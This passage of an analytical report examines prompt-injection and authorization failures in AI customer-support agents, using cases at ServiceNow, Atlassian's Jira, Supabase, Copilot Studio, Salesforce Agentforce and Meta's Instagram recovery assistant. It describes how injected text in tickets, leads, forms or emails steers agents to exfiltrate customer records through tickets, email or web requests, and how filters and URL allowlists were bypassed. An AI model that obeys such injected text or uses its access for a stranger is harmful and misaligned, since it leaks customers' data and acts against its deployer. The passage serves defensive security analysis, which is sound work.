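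These are upper limits. In setting B, an attacker who signs in with his own account gains little, because he could already read his own tickets. The four records are at risk when his text gets into another customer's session, as the payment descriptions did at Bunq, or when the shop mistakes him for that customer. In setting C, the search tool may return only a few tickets at a time. Reading the whole archive at 80 tickets per search, the number of candidates that Nokia's assistant fetches, would take at least 2,500 searches, and somebody might notice, though an attacker who wants one person's address needs only one search.

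The £2,000 in setting D is more certain, because ordinary code enforces both limits. If nobody checked the refunds for a week, the shop would lose £14,000. Without the daily cap, the loss would depend on how many refunds the model could issue before somebody stopped it.

### What thieves found in support tickets

A count of records doesn't measure their value. Two thefts in 2025 suggest that support tickets can be very valuable, even though a complaint about a kettle lid looks worthless. Neither theft is known to have involved prompt injection.

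Drift is Salesloft's AI chatbot, which businesses put on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads. To pass on the information it collected, Drift held access tokens, stored credentials that let one service act inside another without a password. Salesloft confirmed that thieves got into its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the thieves then used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce databases from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, according to a statement by Larsen quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns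 of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

One victim was Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies. Cloudflare (2025) says it used Drift to let website visitors contact it and kept its support cases in Salesforce. On 17 August, the thieves copied the text of those cases in just over three minutes. They got contact details, subject lines and correspondence, but no attachments.

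Cloudflare does not ask customers to put passwords or keys in tickets, but some include them when seeking help or paste in logs that contain them. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which let a program use a customer's Cloudflare account. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. It also told customers to treat any log, token or password they had shared with its support desk as compromised. The thieves searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and the data service Snowflake, so Larsen and colleagues think credentials were the main target.

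Krebs on Security (2025) reports that, beyond Salesforce, the thieves also took valid tokens for hundreds of other services that customers could connect to Salesloft, including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft Azure. The article mentions "authorization sprawl", a term credited to Joshua Wright of the security firm Counter Hack. Wright argues that such intruders often go undetected because they stay within the access a legitimate user already has.

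An attacker who steers a chatbot through a ticket can do only what its tools allow, perhaps a search by order number, while one who steals its login can do everything the login permits, including a bulk export that no tool offered. The Drift theft was an attack of the second kind, so Cloudflare's three minutes would be a misleading estimate for an injection. The two kinds can overlap, however, as Beede's partly disclosed credentials show. A shop's exposure therefore depends on the account's rights as well as the list of tools. A chatbot for greeting website visitors probably did not need to read Cloudflare's whole archive of support cases.

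A ticket's attachments can be more sensitive than its text. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reports that someone got into the chat platform's support data through an outside provider, 5CA, and tried to extort a ransom. The breach may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the provider had used to review appeals about users' ages. It may also have exposed names, email addresses, IP addresses, messages to support staff, purchase histories and the last four digits of payment cards. Discord says that passwords and full card numbers were not involved.

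The parties disagree about much of the rest. 5CA told SecurityWeek that it "was not hacked", that the incident happened outside its systems and that human error may have caused it. It also denied having handled any government-issued IDs for Discord, according to HotHardware's *Discord Data Breach Plot Thickens As Third-Party Firm Denies It Was Hacked*. Zendesk, whose ticket software 5CA uses, said the incident did not involve a vulnerability in its products or a compromise of its systems. The thieves claimed to have more than 2.1 million identity documents, about 30 times Discord's figure.

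They also claimed to have used the login of a single support worker at an outsourcing company to open a support tool that could look up users' phone numbers and switch off multi-factor authentication, the extra check when someone signs in. Techlomedia (2025) reports these claims and notes that Discord had not confirmed them. The claims are weak evidence, because people who steal data have reasons to exaggerate. But a support worker could plausibly have such powers, since customers who lose their phones need help getting back into their accounts. An assistant that runs with the worker's rights could have them too.

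### When one agent can call another

The shop can no longer work out a chatbot's reach from its tools and login once agents can call on one another. Aaron Costello's finding about ServiceNow's Now Assist shows why. Costello was then at AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, including a product for monitoring AI agents.

Now Assist agents can pass on tasks they can't do themselves. A background component searches for a suitable agent on the same team and gives it the task. AppOmni explains that the default settings allowed this. Agents that a company made available in the same chat channel automatically joined one team, often without the company realising it, and each became visible to the others as soon as someone published it.

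Costello set up a test with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, which only an administrator could use. One read and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello then created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and filed a ticket containing injected text under that user's name. When the administrator later had the ticket processed, the agents copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read them. The attack didn't need a tool that sends messages out of the system, because the agents could deliver the data by updating a record.

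ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where the system allowed email, to send record contents to an outside address. These were AppOmni's own tests, not attacks on a real company.

The agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started them, which is ServiceNow's recommended default, and not with those of a service account. Under the formal definition, there was no confused deputy, because the administrator and the agent both had access to the confidential ticket. By Hardy's description there plainly was one, because the administrator's authority served someone else's purpose. Running the agent as the user keeps the user from exceeding their own permissions, but it gives no protection from the people whose text the agent reads.

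ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, it also emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default. Costello agreed that the behaviour was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", and this was what alarmed him (The Hacker News, 2025). He thinks companies should have to switch the feature on themselves.

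ServiceNow is right that its customers control all of these settings and can require a person to approve each sensitive action. AppOmni itself says that such attacks succeed only when tools run without approval. But Costello has the better argument when a company doesn't know that its agents share a team, because it can hardly be expected to change a setting in that case.

A second ServiceNow flaw, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher, is easy to confuse with this one because Costello found both within a few months and both involve Now Assist. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), its official record, describes a way for someone who hasn't signed in to impersonate another user and do whatever that user is allowed to do. It rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, writes that an attacker could start with just an employee's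 email address and then trigger AI agents under that employee's identity.

This flaw was a failure to check who was talking, and exploiting it required no injected text in a ticket. ServiceNow treated it as a vulnerability and had updated most of the systems it hosts by 30 October 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026), which reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The update did not remove the agents' ability to find and call one another, so a company that installed it would still have had that problem.

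Delegation also makes it harder for the last system in the chain to tell whether a request is authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a user who allows an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. A message in the inbox requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that it only had permission to read. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify the finance agent's identity, but it can't tell that the request came from a stranger's email.

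According to ServiceNow's documentation, when one agent calls another, the system checks whether the identity that the first agent runs as may start the second. It does not check whether the person who made the original request may do so. If the first agent runs as an AI user with wide rights, the check will pass for anyone who is allowed to start the first agent, even someone who is not allowed to start the second.

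*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) warns that an agent with overly broad delegated authority can do harm far beyond its task. It proposes that systems should be able to trace the authority at every step back to a person who granted it. Such a trail would help with the invoices, because it would show permission to read but not to pay. It would have helped less in Costello's test, where every step led back to an administrator who had the rights in question. To catch that, the trail would also need to record whose text prompted the action.

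The shop's chatbot in setting B can search only Dana's four tickets. If it can also pass tasks to a refund agent that runs on the service account from setting D, an attacker who can steer both agents can reach everything that account can, even though the chatbot's own permissions haven't changed.

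## How has customer data leaked through support agents?

An attacker can steal customer data through a support agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and has a way to send data to that attacker. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. A chatbot that can open only the shop's help pages has no private data to steal. An assistant that answers employees' questions from manuals written by other employees never reads an attacker's text. An assistant that can only show a plain-text summary on a supervisor's screen may read a hostile ticket along with the whole archive, but it has no way to send the data to the attacker.

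A support agent reads both strangers' messages and customers' records almost by definition. The channel through which data leaks is easier to miss because it is usually an ordinary function, such as replying to a ticket, that nobody thought of as a security matter.

The trifecta is a rule of thumb, and for a support desk it's a little too coarse. Dana's chatbot has all three parts even on Dana's own login, where the only tickets she can get out of it are her own. What matters is whether the writer of a text can receive something that the writer wasn't already allowed to see. If the agent can read everything the writer can, then

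records at risk = records the agent can read − records the writer may already read,

provided that some route leads from the agent back to the writer. Without a route, the number is zero. For Dana and a chatbot on her own login, the result is 4 − 4 = 0. For a staff assistant that can search the whole archive and post replies in Dana's ticket, it is 200,000 − 4 = 199,996. In the public cases, the agent could likewise read far more than the person who wrote the text.

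### When the ticket carries the data back

The simplest way for an attacker to extract customer data is through a ticket he filed himself. He can already read the ticket, so he sees anything the agent writes there. Costello's test of ServiceNow's agents worked this way, as did two demonstrations from the summer of 2025.

Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), of the network security company Cato Networks, published the first on 19 June in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*. They targeted Jira Service Management, Atlassian's service desk software. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Atlassian had launched an MCP server a month earlier that let employees use AI tools to summarise tickets and draft replies. In the test, an outsider filed a ticket, and a support engineer processed it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Atlassian's MCP tools. The model followed instructions in the ticket, used the engineer's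 permissions to fetch internal data that no customer should see, and wrote the data into the ticket.

The engineer's session took every action on the MCP server without the engineer's knowledge, and the outsider never connected to it. The data also didn't go to an unfamiliar server or mailbox, so a security team that watched only outgoing traffic would have had little to notice.

Cato calls this a proof of concept. It names no victims, gives no success rate and doesn't say how much data one ticket could extract. Cato presents the problem as a pattern rather than one vendor's mistake. Neither Cato nor Infosecurity Magazine reports a response from Atlassian. The researchers also found many companies with public service portals of this kind through a web search, but a portal is only an entry point, and the search couldn't show which companies had connected an AI tool behind it.

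Cato sells a product that can filter an agent's tool calls, and Waizel and colleagues recommend a rule that blocks any call to create, add or edit something, or at least raises an alert. Blocking would have stopped this attack, but it would also stop the assistant from posting replies, a large part of what a support desk wants it for. Many ticket systems separate internal notes from public replies, so a company could let the assistant write the notes and leave the replies to the engineer.

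The second demonstration, from July 2025, involved Supabase, a database service popular with small software teams. It came from General Analysis, a firm that tests the security of AI systems. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* describes a developer asking the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through Supabase's MCP server, using a service account that is exempt from row-level security, the rules about who may see which rows. One ticket contains an injection that makes Cursor read a private table of integration tokens, which are credentials for connecting to other services, and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.

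Cursor read what customers had written, with broader access rights than any support worker would have. The company may not list it among its support tools, and a developer looking through tickets probably doesn't think of that as support work. Willison points out that most such attacks need a user to combine several MCP servers, one with private data and another that can send data out, but here a single server supplied all three parts of the trifecta.

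Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, published in September 2025, disputes some of this. The company said it knew of no reported case of a customer losing data through MCP, and that it had never offered a hosted MCP server, only open-source software for others to run. It also objected to the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it said stays fully enforced, although the server may run with higher privileges, "as was this case". The correction is technically fair, but it makes no difference to the people whose tokens are in the table, because row-level security doesn't protect them from an agent whose login is exempt from it.

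In its reply, Supabase acknowledges that its earlier defenses reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its engineers had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands found inside them, and had tested this on weaker models, which are easier to fool. They had also experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. Supabase now advises developers never to connect an AI agent directly to production data, the live records of real customers.

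That is sound advice for a developer building an app, who can work with invented tickets. A support desk can't follow it because Dana needs an assistant that can see real ones.

Supabase and Willison also differ on how much a read-only setting helps. Supabase's documentation already recommended one when General Analysis published. Willison says it removes a part of the trifecta, since the agent can no longer write the stolen data into a ticket. Supabase says injection remains the main concern even with the setting on, because the model may still output private data. They can both be right, because the setting stops the agent from leaking data through the database, but whether an attacker can receive the model's output some other way depends on what else the developer has connected.

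### The replica that emailed out customer records

An agent that can send email can leak customer data without writing it to a ticket. The best-known demonstration involves a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. Microsoft presented the agent on YouTube to show what the platform could do.

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, built and attacked a simplified replica of McKinsey's agent, not the agent itself. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, reports that Zenity connected the replica to a Salesforce sandbox, a test environment, so none of McKinsey's customers were harmed. Some retellings don't mention that the attack was a test on a replica.

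The replica processed every email that reached its inbox, as McKinsey's agent did according to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*. Zenity emailed it from an outside address, and by the end of the test the replica had disclosed the names of its data sources and tools, a complete file of about ten rows listing account owners, and dozens of customer records from Salesforce. No employee read or approved anything during the test. The agent's customer lookup tool and email access were both reasonable for its job, which was to find the right representative for each request and forward the request to them.

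Zenity's demonstration extracted as many records as fit in one email, from a small test database, although Zenity describes exfiltrating the company's entire CRM. It estimates that the agent could send about 100 rows at a time from the file of account owners. If the same limit applied to customer records, extracting the whole database of a shop with 50,000 customers would take 500 emails. An attacker could automate this, but the shop might notice 500 long replies to one address.

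Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, and four days later it rated the flaw critical and paid an $8,000 bounty. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) described the attack publicly in July, and Zenity demonstrated it at DEF CON that summer.

Microsoft didn't explain the fix. Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier that blocks injected prompts before they reach the agent. The original emails no longer worked. Zenity maintains that other wordings would work, though its article reports no successful attack after the fix.

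Zenity Labs also advises companies to specify which email addresses may trigger an agent. That is easy for an internal mailbox, but a support address has to accept mail from strangers. The restriction also works only if the sender's address is genuine.

Capsule Security, another firm in the same business, found a related flaw in Copilot Studio and named it ShareLeak. The injected text entered through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents and lists. The agent then looked up customer data in connected lists and emailed it out through Outlook. According to Claw Times, which draws on reports by VentureBeat and CSO Online, Capsule told Microsoft on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record, lists it as CVE-2026-21520 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

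Claw Times also says the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration". It cites Capsule's testing, in which Microsoft's safety mechanism flagged the request as suspicious but the data was sent anyway. The software meant to stop data leaks didn't react either, because the agent had used an approved Outlook function. The article doesn't make clear whether Capsule ran this test before or after the patch, and only a test run after it would show that the patch had failed. In either case, the test shows that flagging a request may not stop the data from being sent. Simonchik reports that the mitigation required no action from users.

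### Three disclosures at Salesforce

Between September 2025 and September 2026, three firms each showed that they could get customer data out of Agentforce, the product companies use to build agents on Salesforce. All three used Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce web form where any visitor can leave contact details and a message. Salesforce stores these as a lead, the record of a possible buyer.

A sales lead reaches the agent much as a support ticket does. A stranger writes some text, the company stores it, and an employee later asks the agent to deal with it. Zenity's account of how these techniques keep returning includes support cases that Salesforce creates from web forms or emails.

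The first disclosure was ForcedLeak, found by the security company Noma. When an employee asked Agentforce an ordinary question about a new lead, the agent answered it but also followed instructions hidden in the lead's description. It collected data from other leads and put it into an answer that made the employee's browser send the data to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) notes that the description field held up to 42,000 characters, or roughly 7,000 words, far more than a sales enquiry needs.

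Salesforce had a rule to prevent this, which allowed the browser to load content only from approved domains. But according to Willison's *ForcedLeak* and Salesforce Ben, one of those domains had expired. Noma registered it, and the rule then treated Noma's server as trusted. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* gives the severity as 9.1 out of 10, later raised to 9.4.

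Zenity traces this type of route to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing. In June 2025, the security group Aim Labs published EchoLeak, a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that started with an email. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce secured the expired domain and made a list called Trusted URLs mandatory for its AI products from 8 September. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, administrators had to enter every outside domain that their agents legitimately used, or links to those domains would stop working. Noma disclosed the flaw publicly on 25 September.

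Capsule published PipeLeak in April 2026, together with ShareLeak. PipeLeak used the same form as ForcedLeak and also relied on an unsuspecting employee, but the agent sent the data out by email. ForcedLeak's fix, a list of trusted web addresses, didn't help because it doesn't restrict email. In the demonstration the agent extracted many leads at once, and Capsule found no limit on the volume.

Salesforce issued neither a CVE number nor a public advisory when Capsule disclosed this. After VentureBeat's report appeared, a spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that, by default, a person now had to confirm an agent's emails. The company was careful to claim only that it had fixed that scenario, which is all such a fix can do.

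SalesBleed, which Zenity published on 24 September 2026, got around the Trusted URLs list because the list's filter misread certain addresses and let them through. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the attacker needed no login or stolen password, and that the employee didn't have to click on anything. Zenity took company names and deal sizes, and says it could have asked for anything the agent's search tool could reach. In the test environment, the agent could read accounts (the records of existing customers) as well as leads.

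Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, reports that Agentforce could display a message saying it had blocked some content for security reasons when the data had already left. The employee would have concluded that the protection had worked. The malicious lead also stayed in the database, so every later question about it could trigger the injection again.

A second flaw let data leak through Slack, which automatically fetches linked pages to display a preview. A third flaw involved messages that Agentforce could post in Slack, and it is more dangerous to staff than to customers' data.

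Zenity reported all the flaws on 1 June. Poireault writes that Salesforce fixed the filter on 18 August, while Antipov says that Zenity confirmed that fix on 19 August, the fix for one Slack problem on 20 August and the fix for the whole chain on 21 September. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, found no CVE number and no public evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in a real attack. 三村 also stresses that the Trusted URLs list is one layer of defence and was never meant to prevent injection.

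### Fixing one route at a time

In all three Salesforce cases, the vendor's published fixes blocked a route for getting data out or added a safeguard to it. Attackers could still submit text through the form and use it to steer the agent, and the next firm found another route.

Some simple arithmetic shows why progress of this kind is slow. Suppose an agent has n ways of getting data out and each has, independently, a probability q of containing a flaw that nobody has noticed. The attacker needs only one, so the chance that a theft is possible is

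1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With four routes and a 10% chance of a flaw in each, the chance of at least one flaw is 34%. If the vendor closes one route completely, it falls to 27%. If the company then connects the agent to Slack and one other service, the total rises to five routes and the chance to 41%, higher than the original 34%. These numbers are invented, and real flaws aren't independent, but every new connection adds to the total risk. SalesBleed's second route for getting data out existed only for companies that had linked Agentforce to Slack.

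SalesBleed also shows that a closed route can reopen. The list was the right kind of control because ordinary code enforces it. That code had a bug, but ordinary bugs can be found and fixed for good. If Zenity is right about the classifier, Microsoft was in a worse position after the Copilot Studio report, because a patient engineer can list all the ways a product can send data out, but nobody can list all the ways to phrase an injection.

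The names of an agent's tools don't reveal every way it can leak data. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) discusses an assistant that could email its own user without approval. Although the user was entitled to see everything in these messages, opening one could contact an outside server, which an attacker could use to obtain download links to the user's files. Willison considers preventing such leaks the biggest challenge in designing agents. PromptArmor, which sells AI risk assessments, says of Salesforce that filtering addresses covers only one channel, and that the agent's tool calls need their own defences, such as human approval.

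The accounts of the Salesforce fixes include no mention of narrowing what the agent can read. An employee who asks about one new lead needs data on that lead and perhaps the company it came from, but in Zenity's test the agent could also query existing customers' accounts. The two reports of SalesBleed differ on whose access rights the agent used. Antipov describes them as the employee's, and 三村 describes them as the agent's own. Either way, if the search tool had been restricted to the lead in question, the next researcher would still have had a working route for sending data out, but very little data to send. Access to private data is the part of the trifecta that a company can reduce without waiting for the vendor.

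The following table sets the cases side by side. The last column counts from the researchers' report to the vendor's fix.

| Case | Found by | What set the agent going | Data within reach | Way out | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jira Service Management | Cato, 2025 | A support engineer's request | Internal data the engineer could see | The ticket | No fix reported |
| Supabase | General Analysis, 2025 | A developer's request | The database, including tokens | The ticket | No single fix; new advice and settings |
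| Copilot Studio replica | Zenity, 2025 | Any incoming email | A staff file and a test CRM | Email | 62 days |
| ForcedLeak | Noma, 2025 | An employee's question | Leads | Web request | 42 days |
| ShareLeak | Capsule, 2026 | A submitted form | Customer data in SharePoint lists | Email | 52 days |
| PipeLeak | Capsule, 2026 | An employee's request | Leads, in bulk | Email | Report date not public |
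| SalesBleed | Zenity, 2026 | An employee's request | Leads and accounts | Web request; Slack preview | 78 days for the filter, 112 for everything |

Researchers and journalists call several of these attacks "zero-click", and the term covers two different situations. In the Copilot Studio replica, the arrival of an email was enough to trigger the attack, so an attacker could have struck at any hour and tried again a minute later. In SalesBleed, nobody had to click on a bad link, but an employee did have to ask the agent about the lead. The attacker couldn't be sure that would happen, though employees who process new leads would probably do it within a day or two.

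### Has anyone lost data this way?

None of these seven cases has a known victim. Researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves, mostly with invented data, and in several cases the vendor fixed the flaw before it became public.

*Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, appears to misreport Capsule's own tests of ShareLeak and PipeLeak as thefts, saying that the flaws "were exploited in practice". The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the exploitation of ShareLeak as "none" in an assessment included in MITRE's record. That assessment dates from 24 January 2026, nearly three months before Capsule published its findings, so it can't rule out later attacks.

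Supabase says that nobody has reported a leak, but a company can report only what it has noticed. In the Jira demonstration, the stolen data would have looked like an engineer's comment in a ticket. In ShareLeak, the data left through an approved function. A company that doesn't record what its agent read before acting would have trouble recognising either as theft.

Thieves also took a good deal of Salesforce data in 2025 by other means. Besides the theft of Drift's access tokens, Mitchell describes two breaches that became public that August. At Workday, callers claiming to be from HR or IT talked employees into giving them access. At Google, the thieves persuaded administrators to install a fake version of Salesforce's bulk data transfer tool. Neither method required the company to have an AI agent.

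## What unauthorised changes can a misled chatbot make?

Unauthorised changes through a support chatbot have had real victims, unlike the data leaks that researchers have demonstrated. In April and May 2026, strangers took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts after asking Meta's AI support assistant to help them get in. Security specialists disagree about whether this was prompt injection, and the answer affects how a company should prevent it.

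A shop might let its chatbot correct a customer's email address, change an order, issue a refund, close a ticket, add a note or send a message. The harm from a wrong change depends on whether the shop can undo it and who loses out in the meantime. Undoing a change is often harder than it looks: if the database keeps old values, an employee can restore a customer's email address in a minute, but can't recall a week of messages sent to someone else.

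| Unauthorised change | Can the company undo it? | Who bears the loss first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login details, such as a password | Yes, once the owner proves who they are, but not what the intruder read or posted | The customer | Real attacks (Instagram) |
| Contact address in the CRM | Yes, if it kept the old address, but not the messages already sent | The customer | Demonstration |
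| Price of an order | Until it delivers the goods or service | The company | Demonstration |
| Refund | Only if it can get the money back | The company, or the customer who was owed the money | Plausible; benchmark tests |
| Ticket status or internal note | Yes, if somebody notices | The customer whose request goes unanswered | Demonstrated as a way to leak data, otherwise plausible |
| Message in the company's name | No | Whoever believes it | Researchers' tests |

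### Meta's account-recovery assistant

Instagram users who lost access to their accounts had long complained that they couldn't reach a human at Meta. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced the wide release of an AI support assistant that would resolve account problems "from start to finish". It could reset passwords and change profile settings, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to people who couldn't log in, starting with select cases in the US and Canada. In the same announcement, Meta promoted AI as a defence against account takeovers. In one test, its system stopped a takeover by detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which a human reviewer might have considered harmless on its own.

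Customers who can't log in are the hardest to help safely because they lack the usual proof that the account is theirs. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a failure in High Touch Support, the company's account recovery tool. Someone who had lost access could ask the tool to email a password reset link. The system should have rejected any address given in the chat that didn't match the one on the account, but it didn't check this properly and sent links to addresses that had never belonged to the account. Whoever received a link could set a new password.

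The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and list 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. That total is a maximum, although the first report on the filing, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, gave it as "at least" 20,225. SecurityWeek explains that Meta counted users whose password had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose account an intruder had probably entered. Some of them may have been the real owners regaining access.

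The attacks may have started earlier than Meta's dates indicate. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* cites a security blog, The CyberSec Guru, which traced the first mention of the method on Telegram to late March. That would be within weeks of the assistant's wide release. Meta's dates are better evidence because it has the logs, but it can only date the misuse it has found.

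The method spread widely at the end of May, when people posted instructions on Telegram. The best-known accounts affected were the Obama White House's dormant account and those of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that intruders briefly put pro-Iranian images and messages on the White House and Space Force accounts. Meta confirmed the White House account hack but disputed that the intruders had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

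Most of the money was probably in short usernames, which collectors buy on a grey market. The hackers claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total on resale, though sellers have reason to inflate this figure. The trade is old, but earlier thieves had to trick the owner into revealing a password or bribe someone at a phone company rather than simply ask a chatbot.

#### The part two-factor authentication played

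According to Meta's letter, an intruder with a new password could log in only if the owner had not switched on two-factor authentication, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who published the method also said it failed against every account with two-factor authentication, and concludes that even a code by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

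Other reports contradict this. The Decoder's early article says the attack bypassed two-factor authentication entirely, and CPO Magazine reports that some victims said the same. Meta and the hackers are more convincing because they agreed despite having opposite interests. The victims could also be right about their own accounts if thieves were using another method at the same time, as Meta suggests happened to the White House account.

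Two-factor authentication left the bug in Meta's recovery tool in place, so a stranger could still change the password of a protected account. Meta's count leaves out owners who had only their password changed. The protection worked because it was a separate check that the assistant could not waive, but each customer had to switch it on, and those who hadn't were exposed to Meta's bug.

#### Shutdown, resets and the people locked out

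Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled every outstanding reset link the tool had produced. It then required a security check on the affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. In its *Notice of security incident* (2026) to users, dated 12 June, Meta said it had fixed the bug.

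The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that more users lost their accounts on Tuesday 2 June, a day after Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the problem was fixed. Members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. If Meta's letter is accurate, the tool was already off by then, so these users may have been slow to notice an earlier theft or lost their accounts another way.

The intruders could change a password in minutes, but some owners needed far longer to regain access. Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness*, a reprinted Reuters report, says that Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, recovered an account in five to ten minutes. In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, other victims said they had no way to reach a human for help. One user quoted by CPO Magazine had spent six hours trying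 and received four broken links from the support AI. Thieves could sell a username within minutes, so slow recovery made the loss harder to reverse.

Restoring the password also doesn't undo any exposure of private data. The intruders could have read direct messages, dates of birth and contact details, and Meta says it doesn't know what, if anything, they looked at. The notice to users says the intruders may also have had access to linked Facebook and Threads accounts. One unauthorised change gave the intruder access to everything the owner could see, without the assistant disclosing any of it.

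Meta apologised for "any concern" and told users to check their settings and login history. According to the Maine listing, it offered no identity-theft protection. Reuters reports that the incident sent Meta's shares down by more than 5%, though investors were already worried about its spending on AI.

US courts may yet move more of the cost of hacked accounts to the company. In a separate lawsuit, Facebook users who lost their accounts to hackers accuse Meta of failing to help them recover access. In January, Judge William Orrick disagreed with Meta that its terms of service definitively rule out such claims, but he dismissed them for lack of detail and let the users try again (MLex, 2026). By July, a judge had indicated that the revised claims would probably go ahead (Yuan, 2026). The suit concerns the same question of who should pay when customers can't get back into their accounts, though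 it is not about the AI assistant.

### Was it prompt injection?

The Decoder's early article called the attack a prompt injection at its core, on the grounds that a language model can't reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious instruction. Experts who spoke to Reuters also classed it as prompt injection. But Willison (2026), who coined the term, wrote in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* that the attack hardly qualified.

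Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to persuade and trick. Engin Kirda, a professor at Northeastern University, told Reuters that scammers who used to target people now target AI agents.

In its letter, Meta blamed a bug in "a separate code path" rather than the model or the conversation, and wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended".

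Whether this was prompt injection depends on what Meta wanted the model to do, because prompt injection works against the deployer's wishes. If Meta had instructed the model to accept a new address only from the account's owner, the strangers misled it by posing as the owner, which was a direct injection, though a very crude one. But if the model was meant to collect an address and pass it on for other software to check, it worked as intended and nobody misled it.

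Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the assistant's instructions, and Meta has an interest in blaming an ordinary bug because it has pledged up to $145 billion for AI infrastructure. Still, the evidence favours Willison's reading, since the repair Meta promised fits its explanation and the published videos show people making plain requests without trying to override any instructions.

Meta's own wording is too generous, however, because customers used the model and the code behind it as one product, and that product gave other people control of their accounts.

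The security company Check Point's *The Meta AI account recovery incident wasn’t just a chatbot problem* calls the case "an authorization story", meaning that the failure was in what the system allowed the assistant to do and for whom. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) uses the older term "confused deputy". Both companies sell security products, but the older term fits even its strict formal definition, because the recovery tool had permission to change the account and used it on behalf of a stranger who did not.

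### Why the name decides the remedy

If the model was the problem, Meta should train it to be more suspicious, rewrite its instructions or filter what people type. If the missing check was the problem, Meta should add the check. The two remedies differ greatly in what they can promise, because a takeover needs two things to happen:

chance of takeover = chance that the model requests the reset × chance that the rest of the system carries it out.

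For accounts without two-factor authentication, the second factor was close to 1, so an attack's success depended almost entirely on whether the model refused. If a better model had refused 99 of every 100 such requests, attackers making one request for each of the 20,225 accounts would still have taken over about 200, and they could have tried the rest again the next day. A working address check makes the second factor zero for any address that isn't on the account, so the attack fails regardless of the first factor or what the attacker types.

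The system's one check, according to Krebs on Security, was to send a one-time code to the new address. Like Zendesk's verification link, the code proved only that the person controlled a mailbox, not that they owned the account.

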